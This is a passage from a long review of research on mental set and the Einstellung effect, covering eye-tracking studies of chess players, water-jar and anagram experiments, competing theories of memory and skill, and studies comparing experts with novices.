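Sheridan and Reingold's experiment is also a limited replication of the original effect. According to ChessBase's *Psychological warfare and Einstellung effect (1)*, the familiar move was reasonable in only one of their four positions. They also compared experts with novices, who differ in skill much more than grandmasters and candidate masters do, so their results cannot confirm that the effect shrinks among the very best players.

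## Eye-tracking studies of players and puzzle solvers

Chess players who missed the shorter checkmate said they had kept looking for it after noticing the smothered mate. People do not always know what they are paying attention to, so Bilalić and colleagues recorded players' gaze to see whether their attention had really shifted away from the smothered mate.

### From gaze to thought

People see fine detail only in a small area around the point they are looking at, so they move their eyes several times a second to take in a page or a chessboard. An eye tracker, usually a camera aimed at the eyes, records where they look and for how long. Researchers need a further assumption to infer what people are thinking about. A common one, which Marcel Just and Patricia Carpenter proposed in 1976, is that people look at whatever they are currently processing, provided it is in view. *The fundamentals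 of eye tracking part 1* (Hessels, Nuthmann and colleagues, 2024) discusses this assumption, which researchers in some fields dispute.

The assumption is less safe for chess experts, who take in more of the board at once. Hessels and colleagues describe an experiment by Eyal Reingold and others in which players had to spot which piece on a board kept changing, while a computer turned pieces far from their gaze into grey blobs. Experts detected changes over a much larger area than weaker players, but only when the pieces formed a realistic position. Experts also look more at the spaces between pieces, according to *Expertise-dependent visuocognitive performance of chess players in mating tasks*. A strong player can therefore consider a piece without looking straight at it.

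### Searching on the same squares

Bilalić and colleagues gave the two versions of their smothered-mate problem to separate groups of candidate masters. They measured how long the players looked at three squares that matter only for the smothered mate and at four that matter only for the three-move win. Because some players took longer than others, the researchers treated the first ten seconds and the last five separately and divided the time in between into four equal parts.

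Players with the two-solution version soon found the smothered mate and said they were looking for something shorter, but they kept looking mostly at the smothered-mate squares and little at the squares needed for the shorter win. Players with the one-solution version looked about equally at both sets of squares at first, then concentrated on the right ones shortly before announcing the answer.

Bilalić and colleagues conclude that a familiar solution steers attention. Once players recognise the smothered mate, they look at the pieces it involves. What they see there fits the idea and makes it seem right, and they notice less of what would suggest another plan. They are unaware of this and believe they are searching with an open mind.

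The experiment also helps to answer the objection that players gave up too soon. According to Scientific American's *Why Your First Idea Can Blind You to a Better One*, the five players with the two-solution version took 37 seconds on average to declare the smothered mate the fastest win. Players given the one-solution version without having seen the other also took 37 seconds to find the short win. The two groups therefore spent about equally long on the problem, although the first group used some of that time to find and check the smothered mate.

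Players who had seen the two-solution version first needed 78 seconds on the one-solution version. Bilalić and colleagues attribute this delay to the lasting influence of the smothered mate. But these players had just settled on the smothered mate in a nearly identical position, so part of the delay may have come from assuming that it still worked and being slow to notice that a bishop had moved.

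The layout of the position limits what the gaze data can show. White sacrifices the queen on a square next to two of the four squares that matter only for the short win. A candidate master looking at the sacrifice square could probably see both of those adjacent squares too. The claim in Scientific American that people "literally do not see" the details they need is therefore too strong. Still, the board was almost the same for both groups, so its layout cannot explain why their gaze differed.

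### Good moves and blunders

In *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, Sheridan and Reingold largely avoided the layout problem by placing the familiar move and the better move in different parts of the board. Their 17 experts had an average Canadian rating of 2223, and their 17 novices were unrated but active club players. Each player had up to three minutes to choose White's best move in each of 12 positions, eight of which were included to disguise the experiment's purpose.

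In each of the four test positions, the pieces in one corner suggested a familiar checkmate that a black defender made impossible. The familiar move was a check in that corner. This check was a blunder in three of the positions. In the fourth, it improved White's game, but a quieter move elsewhere was better.

Eight of the 17 players in each group chose the familiar move when it was good, but no expert chose it when it was a blunder.

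All the players noticed the corner quickly, experts after 0.4 seconds on average and novices after 0.7, and both groups spent just over 60% of their time looking at it. To see how gaze changed, Sheridan and Reingold divided each player's time on a position into quarters. In the position with the good familiar move, the nine experts who chose a better one looked at the corner less and less. The eight experts and eight novices who chose the familiar move showed no reliable decline, and these experts were no better than the novices at looking away. In the positions with blunders, experts and novices both gradually looked away from the corner.

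Interviews after the experiment support the explanation that a visible flaw prompts players to keep searching, but they also complicate it. Two of the eight experts and four of the eight novices who chose the good familiar move thought it led to checkmate. They therefore had no reason to look further, and their mistake was a miscalculation. Most of the others thought the move would improve White's position, although several experts doubted it was the best. Unlike the candidate masters in the earlier study, these players had not said they were looking for an alternative. Their steady gaze may show only that they were satisfied with the move.

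The order of the positions may also explain part of the contrast between good moves and blunders. Every player saw the position with the good familiar move third, and the positions with blunders seventh, ninth and twelfth. By then, some players may have become suspicious of tempting checks. The better move may also have been harder to find in some positions than in others.

Players who look at the familiar part of the board are not always stuck. Experts who found a better move returned to the familiar corner more often than those who did not, but for shorter periods. Some were working out how the better move would help an attack there, for instance by bringing a distant knight into play. Measuring the total time a player spends looking at an area can therefore overestimate how strongly the familiar idea holds their attention, so Sheridan and Reingold recommend counting separate visits as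 well.

### Interference without a biased gaze

Researchers can use anagrams to look for the same mechanism without chess experts, since nearly all adults have long experience with words. Earlier experiments had found that people are slower to find HEART in the word EARTH than in the meaningless string THREA. Ellis and Reingold tracked the gaze of 60 students as they solved 72 puzzles based on this effect. Each puzzle had three letters in the middle and three single letters around them. The students had 45 seconds to make a five-letter word from the middle letters and two of the single ones. For the answer TOUCH, for example, the middle letters could appear as the word CUT or as the meaningless UTC.

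Students took 15.3 seconds on average to solve the puzzles with a word in the middle and 13.4 seconds to solve those with a meaningless string. They solved about the same proportion of each, 52% and 54%.

Each time students looked at the middle letters, they looked away sooner if the letters formed a word, and they looked longer at the single letters. Ellis and Reingold explain that a word is easy to remember, so people can keep it in mind while looking elsewhere, but they then find it hard to break the word up and fit new letters into it.

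This result shows that familiar material can interfere with problem solving without attracting the solver's gaze. It doesn't refute the explanation of the chess results, because the two tasks differ. A smothered mate is a complete answer that competes with a better one, whereas CUT is only part of the puzzle. Its letters also belong in the answer, so looking at them is not a mistake. The effect was also smaller, a delay of about two seconds, while the candidate masters failed completely.

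### Does gaze change before the discovery?

In *Differences in the distribution of attention to trained procedure*, Ninomiya, Terai and Miwa (2022) point out that the chess studies cannot rule out that players' gaze shifts only after they have found a better move. Players who have found one will naturally look at the squares it involves, and in that case the shift cannot have caused the discovery. Some of Sheridan and Reingold's experts may have found the better move well before they announced it, which could explain why they looked away from the corner towards the end.

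To separate the two stages, Ninomiya and colleagues used a long series of water-jar problems. In one of them, jars A to E held 65, 63, 79, 24 and 41 units, and the target was 14. Students first learned to use the formula C − D − E (79 − 24 − 41). They were then given 50 problems in which C − A (79 − 65) also worked. The jars for the long method were on the right of the screen, and jar A was on the left. With this design, the researchers could examine where students looked on problems they were still solving by the long method.

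The gaze analysis compared 21 students who found the short method with 15 who never did. The table shows the share of time each group spent looking at the left side. Because the second group never found the method, the researchers estimated its later figures for a comparable point in the series.

| Problem | Found the short method | Never found it |
|---|---|---|
| First regular practice problem | 14% | 16% |
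| Two before the discovery | 11% | 3% |
| One before the discovery | 12% | 3% |
| The discovery itself | 32% | 3% |

The groups started out alike, but as they repeated the formula, the students who never found the short method almost stopped looking at the unused jars, while the others kept glancing at them about as often as before. The groups already differed in this way while both were still giving the long answer. Ninomiya and colleagues interviewed the students and excluded four who had found the short method before they reported it.

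This is better evidence than the chess studies provide that gaze changes first, but it does not show that the extra glances caused the discovery. Bored or curious students may have both looked around more and thought more about other methods. Ignoring jars that a formula doesn't use is also an efficient way to apply it. The sample was too small to rule out moderate differences between the groups at the start.

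Even a shift in gaze that comes before the answer may result from a partial solution. In a 2011 anagram experiment that Ellis and Reingold summarize, several seconds before solving the puzzle, people began to look less at a letter that did not belong in the answer, even when the answer seemed to come out of nowhere. Their gaze apparently reflected knowledge they were not yet aware of having.

Graf, Danek and colleagues (2023), in *Tracing Cognitive Processes in Insight Problem Solving*, found a much later shift with a matchstick puzzle. They asked 61 people to correct the equation VI = VI + VI by moving one stick. Most people try to change the numerals, but the solution is to turn the plus sign into an equals sign, which gives VI = VI = VI. Those who solved it within five minutes looked at the plus sign hardly more than the others did until just before they answered, when they may already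 have had the idea.

Graf and colleagues also show that common statistical methods can make a sudden shift look gradual, because a straight line fitted to the data spreads the change over earlier periods. Sheridan and Reingold averaged data from several players and tested for straight-line trends across quarters, so their experts may have turned away from the familiar move abruptly, each at a different moment.

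### Redirecting attention

Researchers can test more directly whether gaze matters by changing where people look. Only 34% of Graf and colleagues' participants solved the matchstick puzzle within five minutes. The researchers then told the rest that they could change the operators too. They soon spent about twice as long looking at the plus and equals signs as before, yet only a further 11% of participants found the solution. Looking at the right part of the problem was not enough. However, those who received the hint had already failed for five minutes, so they may have found the puzzle especially hard. The hint also gave them information, which makes it difficult to isolate the effect of gaze.

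Other experiments suggest that guiding attention can help. Xing, Rong and colleagues (2018), in *The Effect of the Embodied Guidance in the Insight Problem Solving*, report that gestures improved performance on matchstick puzzles. One form of attention guidance also helped people with Duncker's radiation problem, which asks how to destroy a tumour with rays without damaging the surrounding healthy tissue. These experiments did not involve experts or a familiar solution that worked, so they cannot show that redirecting a chess player's gaze would overcome the Einstellung effect.

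Bilalić and colleagues propose that the same bias in attention may explain many other errors, including confirmation bias (the tendency to seek evidence for what one already believes) and radiologists' failure to notice a second abnormality after finding one. They present this as a question for further research. Even in chess, the evidence that players keep looking at a good familiar solution comes from two positions and 13 players (five candidate masters and the eight experts who chose the good familiar move).

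A stronger test would take candidate masters who had already found the smothered mate and, without telling them why, draw one group's gaze to the squares of the short win and another group's gaze to irrelevant squares. If more players in the first group then found the short win, biased gaze would be part of the cause. If the groups did equally badly, the obstacle would more likely be how players interpret what they see.

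## Theories and computational models of mental set

A theory of mental set has to explain why the familiar solution comes to mind first, and why people who keep looking still don't find the better one. The first is fairly easy to explain, because theories of expertise and skill learning all predict that people recall well-practised solutions quickly and with little effort. The theories differ over what practice leaves in memory, and so over how a rarer solution could still come to mind.

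### Patterns, rules and stored examples

According to chunking theory, which William Chase and Herbert Simon proposed in 1973, chess players learn to recognise many small groups of pieces, called chunks, as single units. Fernand Gobet and Simon later extended this into template theory. With enough experience, a chunk can grow into a template, a larger pattern with a fixed core and slots for details that vary between positions. Players also learn which plans and moves go with each pattern, so recognising the pattern brings them to mind.

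Bilalić and colleagues use this theory to explain the smothered-mate results. Players have met the smothered mate in many settings, so many chunks lead to it. The three-move win is rarer, so fewer chunks lead to it and players take longer to recall it. Stronger players have more and finer chunks, so they are more sensitive to small differences between positions.

In the psychologist John Anderson's theory, ACT-R, skill consists largely of production rules of the form "if the goal is X and the situation is Y, do Z". Anderson (1996) describes the mind as storing many such rules, along with simple facts, and selecting those that have tended to be useful in similar circumstances. Rules that produce good results grow stronger, and the strongest matching rule is applied.

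In an earlier report, Anderson explains how practice changes the rules themselves. Composition merges rules that regularly follow each other, and proceduralization builds specific facts into a rule so that the person no longer has to recall them. Someone dialling a friend's number at first recalls and dials one digit at a time. With practice, the person acquires a rule for dialling two digits together, and eventually a single rule for dialling the whole number when the goal is to call Mary. Some people, including Anderson, then know certain numbers only by dialling them.

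The long water-jar formula has four steps: fill B, pour off A, and pour off C twice. If each use merged neighbouring steps in pairs, two uses would turn the formula into one rule. A person applying that rule would never compare A and C with the target, and so would never consider the short method. This fits the experiment by Crooks and McNeil, where one practice problem was enough to keep most students from using the short method. If the rule grew stronger with further practice, that would explain why failures on the one-solution problem became common only after much more of it.

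Logan (1988), in *Toward an Instance Theory of Automatization*, proposes that practice adds examples to memory and leaves the original method unchanged. Children first add numbers by counting. Each time they attend to a sum, they store a separate trace of it with its answer, and attending to the same sum later retrieves those traces. The traces race against one another and against counting, and whichever finishes first supplies the answer. The more traces there are, the sooner the fastest one is likely to finish, so response time (RT) falls along a curve:

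RT = a + b × N^(−c)

Here N is the number of practice trials, a is the fastest time a person can reach, b is how much the person can improve, and c is the rate of learning.

Instance theory has trouble explaining the original water-jar effect. Logan expects little transfer to new items, yet Luchins changed the numbers in every puzzle, so no stored trace exactly matched the next puzzle. The theory needs to explain how people retrieve traces of similar problems, as Bilalić and colleagues point out in connection with chess. The proposed race between memory and calculation is also disputed. Timothy Rickard had people practise invented arithmetic problems, and by about the 60th exposure they were solving them entirely from memory. Their times followed Logan's curve within each strategy but not overall, and Rickard concluded that the results did not support instance theory.

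### A toy race

Bilalić and colleagues propose a two-stage model in which the brief search after the first idea consists mostly of recalling other moves and checking where they lead. This can explain why the experts who found the short win searched for about as long as those who missed it.

A deliberately simplified calculation shows how. Suppose that a player has n stored traces of the better solution and that each has a constant chance of coming to mind, at a rate of 0.01 per second. The chance of retrieving at least one of them within t seconds is

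P = 1 − e^(−0.01 × n × t)

In nine more seconds of search, a player with ten traces has a 59% chance of finding the better solution and a player with three traces has a 24% chance, even though both try equally hard and think equally flexibly. The player with three traces would need 30 seconds to reach 59%.

The average time people need to find a solution also gives an estimate of the retrieval rate in this kind of race. Candidate masters took an average of 120 seconds to solve the one-solution version of the smothered-mate problem. At that rate, each would have a 6% chance of finding the short win in an eight-second search, and there would be about a 50% chance that all eleven would fail. Masters took an average of 44 seconds, which implies a 17% chance in eight seconds, and 18% of them succeeded. Slow recall and a short search could therefore produce roughly these results even if the smothered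 mate did not block the alternative. The estimates are crude because the solution times cover more than the search.

The eye-tracking experiment is harder to explain this way. Candidate masters who had not seen the two-solution version solved the one-solution version in 37 seconds on average, while the five given the two-solution version spent 37 seconds on it and all failed to find the better solution. If those five had searched for it at the same rate throughout, the chance of all of them failing would be under 1%. If they had searched for only half that time, it would be about 8%. So the smothered mate probably did more than come to mind first.

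### The attention loop

Bilalić and colleagues turn their explanation of the gaze results into a general theory. Recognising a situation activates a schema, which steers attention towards features that support it, and those features keep the schema active. The person overlooks details that do not fit or dismisses them as irrelevant.

In the toy race, this would lower the rate at which each trace of the better solution comes to mind. If the rate fell from 0.01 to 0.002 per second, ten traces would give a 16% chance of success within nine seconds, down from 59%. An expert could then know the better solution well and still be unlikely to think of it.

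Besides the players' gaze, Bilalić and colleagues cite an older experiment in which people glimpsed playing cards with the colours reversed. Even with a full second to look, people often reported a black three of hearts as red. They also cite the finding that people recall fewer American states if the experimenter first gives them some of the names. This fits an explanation based on gaze less well because the task has nothing to look at, so the active names must interfere with the others within memory. If the same interference happens in chess, biased gaze could be partly a by-product of it.

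The third experiment in the 2008 chess study shows that a solution can come to mind and still fail. Bilalić and colleagues recruited 12 specialists in one opening and showed them three similar positions. In the first, Black's standard plan of advancing a particular pawn was correct. In the second, White's bishop stood on a different square, so the plan no longer worked, as all the players knew. In the third, the bishop was still on that square, but a white knight had also moved and could no longer help refute the plan, so the plan was correct again.

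Four of the five grandmasters found the right plan in the third position, and none of the seven weaker players did. Most of the players mentioned the plan but rejected it. A race between memories cannot explain this, because they had already retrieved the right idea. The attention loop explains it better, since the bishop could remind players of their earlier judgment and keep them from considering the knight properly. The grandmasters who succeeded were also dissatisfied with the other plans, so they re-examined the rejected one more closely. They may have been better at judging those other plans, in which case knowledge helped them even here.

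### Fast defaults and slow analysis

Another account treats mental set as a failure to correct a first impression. As Yuan and colleagues describe it, people quickly form a default interpretation of a task, the most plausible one given its features, their goals and their past experience. Slower analysis can override this default, but only if the person detects a conflict between it and the task and can think of an alternative.

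This account explains why a visible flaw in the familiar solution helps people find a better one, as it did in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*. The flaw creates a conflict that they can detect, whereas a familiar solution that works does not. People can correct even highly automatic actions when something is visibly wrong. Bilalić and colleagues note that typists can stop within a couple of keystrokes of discovering an error, and that expert table tennis players adjust the bat during the last 150 milliseconds of the ball's flight.

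Yuan and colleagues cite evidence that repeating a strategy can reduce early activity in the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, a brain region involved in detecting conflict. Practice may therefore weaken conflict detection as well as strengthen the habit. But activity there could also fall simply because the task has become easier.

The chess players who missed the short win were looking for it, so they had already begun analysis. Defenders of the account therefore have to say that no competing idea was available. The account does not explain where such an idea would come from, so they also need one of the theories of memory. In Yuan and colleagues' own test, easily recalled answers seemed to protect students from a mental set, but the result gave the account only weak support.

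### Mental set as a saving of effort

Binz and Schulz's model formalizes the idea that repeating what worked is a reasonable way to save effort. It starts with a person's existing preferences among methods and adjusts them towards methods with higher rewards, with a penalty for the time the adjustment takes.

A standard way to write such a trade-off makes the chance of choosing a method proportional to

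prior preference × e^(β × value)

where β is larger when the person has more time to decide. For a simple illustration (the numbers are invented), suppose that practice has left someone with a 95% preference for the long water-jar method and 5% for the short one, and that the short one is worth one unit more. With β = 1, the person chooses the short method 13% of the time. With β = 4, this rises to 74%. On a one-solution problem, the long method gives a wrong answer, so the short one might be worth three units more. With β = 1, the person would still try the long method about half the time. A policy of this kind can therefore produce outright failures as well as inefficient solutions.

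Binz and Schulz's model assumes that people prefer solutions that take little physical effort, avoid demanding mental computation, and learn which kinds of problem to expect. With all three assumptions, but not with fewer, it reproduces all the effects of the conditions that Binz and Schulz list from Luchins's experiments: telling people to pay more attention, changing the number of problems, alternating between types of problem and imposing time pressure. This is an impressive range for so few assumptions, but the results were already known when Binz and Schulz built the model, and they came from people with only minutes of practice. The model's success shows that mental set could be an efficient policy, but not that people arrive at it by weighing effort, since strengthened rules or stored traces could produce the same behaviour.

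Sovansky and Ohlsson (2016), in *When High WMC Promotes Mental Set*, assume nearly the opposite about effort, that repeating a remembered solution is the most demanding strategy. WMC is working memory capacity, the amount of information a person can keep in mind while using it. Their computer program first tries to repeat a remembered solution. If that fails, it picks whichever jars bring it closest to the target, and as a last resort it chooses jars partly at random. They ran one version that could remember five steps and another that could remember three, too few for the long formula.

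The five-step version used the long method on 90% of the first two-solution problems, and the three-step version never did. Among 67 students who solved the same puzzles, those with greater capacity used the short method somewhat less often (r = −0.28). This fits poorly with an effort-saving account, because people with greater capacity should find it easier to search. However, the correlation is weak, and the difference between the highest- and lowest-capacity groups was not significant.

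The program also differs from people in important ways. Both versions always solved the one-solution problem, but only 59% of the high-capacity students and 68% of the low-capacity students did. After that problem, the program kept using the short method, whereas many of Luchins's volunteers went back to the long one. The program models a preference for a remembered solution but has nothing that would keep a person stuck when that solution fails. Modeling people's behavior is difficult partly because researchers disagree about which strategies people use with the jars, as Sovansky Winter and Ohlsson point out in *Strategy Specificity as a Predictor of Mental Set on the Water Jar Task*. They found that mental set was related to how specific a person's strategy was.

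### Where the predictions differ

The theories were mostly designed to explain other things, so several of the predictions in this table are inferences from how each mechanism works.

| Account | With more expertise | When shown a better solution | After a change of rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chunks and templates | Less mental set, because finer patterns lead to rarer solutions | Experts recognise its merits if it fits patterns they know | Trouble where known patterns now call for different moves |
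| Strengthened rules (ACT-R) | Depends on which rules practice has strengthened | People understand it but may keep using the old rule | Slow adjustment while the old rule remains strong |
| Stored instances | Depends on the number of traces of each solution | One new trace competes with many old ones | Old answers intrude on problems that look the same |
| Attention loop | A stronger schema has more pull, but experts see its flaws sooner | People may still judge it by features that favour the old one | Little adjustment until failure is obvious |
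| Default and override | Less mental set if experts have more alternatives in mind | Easier to override the default | Quick adjustment once errors are clear |
| Saving of effort | Depends on how often searching has paid off | People switch if the gain exceeds the cost of learning it | People switch when the old method stops paying |

Showing people a better solution removes the need to search for it. In Pope-Caldwell and Washburn's experiment, most students who watched a video of the shortcut then used it, as the effort-saving and override accounts predict. Anderson's theory may explain why a minority did not. It holds that people first store new information as a fact, which they must interpret each time they use it, while they can apply a practised rule directly. Instance theory could offer a similar explanation, since one viewing adds only one memory trace to the many already stored. But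 these students may have thought the shortcut was not allowed, so their behaviour cannot show whether either explanation is right.

Anderson and Logan give different reasons why people have trouble when rules change. Anderson argues that a faulty fact is easy to mark as false and ignore, but a faulty procedure is much harder to correct. In Logan's theory, the original method stays available, just as adults can still add by counting. People should therefore cope fairly well when new rules produce unfamiliar-looking problems, and badly when the problems look the same but need different answers. Experiments with altered rules of bridge are relevant to this prediction, as is the theory of cognitive entrenchment.

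The best evidence for choosing between the theories of memory is that the strongest chess players often saw the rarer, better move before the familiar one. Bilalić and colleagues think this counts against ACT-R and instance theory, because the familiar move should have a stronger rule in ACT-R and more traces in instance theory. Template theory can explain the result, since a small detail of the position may lead directly to the rare move. The argument against instance theory seems less decisive given the toy race, in which each solution's chance of coming first equals its share of the traces. Grandmasters and international masters saw the better move first half the time, which would require equal numbers of traces for the two moves. That is possible, because the researchers called a move familiar if an average player would be likely to spot it, and a grandmaster may have met both moves equally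 often.

Memory experiments give template theory firmer support. Experts recall a chess position less well if researchers have shifted part of it across the board or replaced it with its mirror image. A mirror image preserves which pieces attack and defend one another, so experts who relied only on general rules about attack and defence should recall it equally well. Experts apparently also remember patterns tied to particular squares. If their skill depends on such specific knowledge, ten more years of experience could either increase or reduce their flexibility, depending on how many exceptions to the usual solution they encountered.

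## Comparisons between people of different expertise

In the chess experiments, the strongest players were the least likely to miss the better solution. They had spent years learning the game, so their knowledge could help as well as mislead them. Several well-known studies that seem to show the opposite used tasks only loosely related to what people knew, and in some of them the researchers deliberately made that knowledge a distraction.

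### Baseball fans and word puzzles

The psychologist Jennifer Wiley asked whether knowing a lot about baseball could act as a mental set. *Expertise as mental set* (Wiley, 1998) reports three experiments on this question, and *Negative Effects of Domain Knowledge on Creative Problem Solving* (Wiley, 1997) describes two from the same doctoral research. The experiments use the Remote Associates Task, a 1962 creativity test in which people see three words and look for a fourth that forms a familiar phrase with each. For "blue", "knife" and "cottage", the answer is "cheese".

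Wiley wrote ten puzzles whose first word also occurs in a baseball term. One begins with "plate" and "broken". A baseball fan is likely to think of "home", which gives "home plate" and "broken home". If the third word is "rest", "home" is correct. In the misleading version, the third word is "shot", and the answer is "glass". The words appeared one at a time, so people had more than twelve seconds to settle on "home" before the third word ruled it out. They then had 30 seconds to find the answer.

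After the puzzles, the participants took a 45-question test on baseball. Wiley classed those who got fewer than 15 questions right as low-knowledge and the rest as high-knowledge. Even the low-knowledge group in the first experiment could recognise the baseball terms in the puzzles.

The first experiment had 24 participants and the second had 40. In the second, half the participants began with a supposed memory task that put the misleading answers in their minds.

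| Group | Solved neutral puzzles | Solved misleading puzzles | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, low knowledge | 50% | 40% | 10 |
| First experiment, high knowledge | 50% | 15% | 35 |
| Second experiment, low knowledge, no reminder | 53% | 46% | 7 |
| Second experiment, high knowledge, no reminder | 64% | 27% | 37 |
| Second experiment, low knowledge, reminder | 58% | 32% | 26 |
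| Second experiment, high knowledge, reminder | 58% | 36% | 22 |

Without a reminder, the misleading puzzles hurt people with high baseball knowledge much more than those with low knowledge. The reminder hurt the low-knowledge group but had no significant effect on the high-knowledge group. According to Wiley, the baseball meaning comes to a fan's mind anyway, so a reminder adds nothing.

Knowing more about baseball did not help people even when the baseball answer was correct. In the first experiment, the high-knowledge group solved 38% of those puzzles and the low-knowledge group 40%. The task therefore showed how knowledge can hurt without giving it a chance to help, whereas experts can usually benefit from their knowledge in their own work. Wiley acknowledges that the experiments did not test experts on creative problems in their own field. The participants were also not experts by any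 demanding standard, since a student could join the high-knowledge group by answering a third of the questions.

A larger study, *Effects of Working Memory Capacity on a Remote Associates Task* (Ricks, Turley-Ames and Wiley, 2006), gives the main result only limited support. In data from 115 students, those who got the misleading puzzles did significantly worse than those who got the consistent ones. The gap was somewhat wider among students who knew more about baseball, but the increase was not significant. The test was less sensitive than Wiley's, because each student got only one of the two kinds of baseball puzzle.

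Ricks and colleagues focused mainly on working memory capacity. Students with greater capacity generally solved more puzzles, but not among those who knew a lot about baseball and got the misleading puzzles. In that group, students with middling capacity did best. Ricks and colleagues suggest that high capacity may let people concentrate too hard on a wrong answer. Sovansky and Ohlsson's water-jar results are consistent with this idea, but both findings are weak. In the baseball study, the interaction behind the idea explained only 2% of the variation in scores and was not statistically significant.

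### Warnings, breaks and partners

Wiley and Jolly (2003) report in *When two heads are better than one expert* that warning people not to use their baseball knowledge did not help them. So the high-knowledge participants were not failing simply because they thought the experimenter wanted baseball answers.

In Wiley's second experiment, everyone tried the puzzles twice, with the second attempt coming either immediately or after about ten minutes of other tasks. Among people who had not received the reminder, the break helped only those with low knowledge. They solved 21% of the misleading puzzles they had missed the first time if they took a break and 7% if they did not. The high-knowledge group solved 11% with a break and 12% without one.

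Wiley concludes that knowledgeable people do better to keep working than to take a break, but her figures support this less well than they seem to. In the high-knowledge group without the reminder, continuing straight away helped only with the neutral puzzles, which had no baseball answer to mislead people. Those who continued solved 56% of the neutral puzzles they had missed, compared with 21% for those who took a break, and each percentage comes from only about five people. According to Wiley and Jolly, only a hint about the solution during the break had helped high-knowledge people get past the wrong answer.

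Wiley and Jolly then tested people in pairs. Seven pairs had two members with low baseball knowledge, seven had two with high knowledge, and seven had one of each. The mixed pairs solved about eight of the ten misleading puzzles, while both other kinds of pair solved about six. The mixed pairs' advantage was significant over the low-knowledge pairs but not over the high-knowledge pairs. In the mixed pairs, the two partners supplied about equal shares of the correct answers.

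Wiley and Jolly also argue that the mixed pairs did better than the partners would have done separately. They put the expected score at six puzzles, because in earlier experiments low-knowledge people solved about four on average and high-knowledge people about two. But the pairs had up to two minutes for each puzzle, compared with 30 seconds in the experiments Wiley described in 1997, so the extra time may account for much of the gain.

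Pairs in which both partners knew a lot about baseball did as well as pairs in which both knew little, so knowing about baseball was no longer a disadvantage. Wiley and Jolly suggest that hearing the wrong answer helped people realise they were stuck. More time to work could have had the same effect.

### Waitresses, bartenders and tilted glasses

In *The Price of Expertise*, Hecht and Proffitt (1995) gave people a task that Jean Piaget had used with children. Participants saw a drawing of a glass tilted by 50 degrees and were asked to draw the surface of the water in it. The surface should be horizontal, but many adults draw it sloping in the direction of the tilt.

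Hecht and Proffitt expected people who carry drinks for a living to do worse at drawing the surface of the liquid in a tilted glass. To avoid spilling, a waitress has to watch the liquid's level relative to the rim of the glass, not the ground. If she views the drawing the same way, the tilted glass will distort her sense of horizontal. The researchers tested six groups of 20 people in Munich, including waitresses who served at the Oktoberfest, and counted lines within five degrees of horizontal as correct.

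| Group | Correct | Median error |
|---|---|---|
| Waitresses | 25% | 21.5° |
| Housewives | 30% | 11.5° |
| Female students | 65% | 2.75° |
| Bartenders | 40% | 12° |
| Bus drivers | 75% | 1° |
| Male students | 80% | 2.25° |

The bartenders provide the best evidence for the theory. They did much worse than the bus drivers, who had similar schooling and were on average 16 years older, so age cannot explain the bartenders' errors. The evidence from the waitresses is weaker, since nearly as many waitresses as housewives answered correctly. Bilalić and colleagues object that waitresses and bartenders are experts in serving drinks, not in judging the angle of water, so the study does not test them on their own task.

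Two years later, *Experience and the Water-Level Task Revisited* (Vasta, Rosenberg and colleagues, 1997) found the opposite. The study compared North American bartenders, waiters and waitresses with salespeople and clerical workers of the same gender, age and education. The people who served drinks were more accurate on two versions of the task. This study was also small, with 20 people in each group.

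Tenney, Rochford and colleagues (2026), in *A Replication Examining Occupational Experience and Performance on the Water-Level Task*, repeated the 1995 study, again at the Oktoberfest, following a plan they had registered before collecting data. They compared drawings by 200 servers and bartenders, who had an average of nine years in such work, with drawings by 170 students and bus drivers who had no such experience. The average error was 9.2 degrees for the experienced group and 9.5 degrees for the other. The experienced group gave correct answers slightly more often (59% against 51%), but this difference could easily be due to chance. Adjusting for gender, age and education changed the results little. A study of this size would have had more than a 99% chance of detecting harm from experience as large as the 1995 results implied.

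The replication was not exact. Only 17 people in the inexperienced group were bus drivers, and the rest were students. Students had done well in 1995, so including so many of them should have made it easier to find a disadvantage for the servers. Tenney and colleagues also left out housewives. They learned that the original housewives were recruited through the mother of one of the researchers, and they calculated from the original data that the waitresses and bartenders had hardly differed from the housewives, so nearly all the original effect came from the comparison with students and bus drivers.

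Tenney and colleagues also watched the servers at work and found that they seemed more concerned with putting heavy mugs down quickly than with avoiding spills, which casts doubt on the idea that the job trains people to watch the rim. Serving drinks most likely neither helps nor harms performance much on this task. Many authors still cite the 1995 study as evidence that experience can make people worse, often without mentioning the contrary result from 1997.

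### Feeling like an expert

Experts usually know more than other people and also think of themselves as experts. Ottati, Price and colleagues (2015) tried to study this self-perception separately from actual knowledge in *When self-perceptions of expertise increase closed-minded cognition*. They propose an "earned dogmatism" effect, in which people who feel like experts become more closed-minded because social norms entitle experts to be dogmatic.

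Business Insider's *There's a surprising danger to becoming an expert in your field* describes an experiment in which 50 people recruited online took either an easy or a difficult general knowledge test. The easy test was meant to make people feel knowledgeable. In an interview broadcast by WVAS (2015), Victor Ottati said that people who had just succeeded responded in a more closed-minded way than people who had just failed. This comparison doesn't show whether success closed people's minds or failure made them more willing to listen.

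Attempts to repeat the experiments have had mixed results. In 2018, the psychologist Robert Calin-Jageman reported that the effect appeared with only some of the methods used to make people feel like experts. Feeling like an expert after a short quiz may also have little in common with the confidence a surgeon or an engineer builds over decades. Research on people's actual knowledge is also inconclusive. *Political Expertise and Open-Minded Cognition* (Ottati, Wilson and colleagues, 2018) describes mixed evidence on whether politically knowledgeable people are more open-minded.

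The earned-dogmatism experiments are about how willing people are to consider others' views. Even if the effect is real, it could not explain why chess players who were looking for a shorter checkmate failed to find it. It could matter more when someone else shows an expert a better solution.

### What can distort the comparison

A familiar solution can seem to affect some groups more than others merely because they don't find the problem equally hard. Suppose that seeing the familiar solution divides everyone's odds of finding the better one by ten. A beginner's chance might fall from 2% to 0.2%, an intermediate player's from 50% to 9%, and an expert's from 98% to 83%. The intermediate player's chance drops by 41 percentage points, the expert's by 15 and the beginner's by less than two. The intermediate player would therefore look the most rigid, even though all three players' odds fell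 by the same factor.

A test cannot measure the effect if its problems are far too hard or too easy for the people taking it. Beginners who never solve a problem cannot do worse when a familiar solution is added, and experts who always solve it may have been slowed down without failing. Hecht and Proffitt suspected a similar limit among their waitresses, whose errors were already so large that they could hardly have been much larger than the housewives'. Researchers therefore need problems of several levels of difficulty to compare groups fairly.

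Age also complicates these comparisons, because people with long experience are usually older. In earlier studies of the water-level task, teachers aged 40 to 72 did much worse than college students. A later, larger study, which Tenney and colleagues cite, found no decline until about 60. A researcher who compared veteran waitresses with students could therefore mistake an effect of age or schooling for an effect of experience serving drinks.

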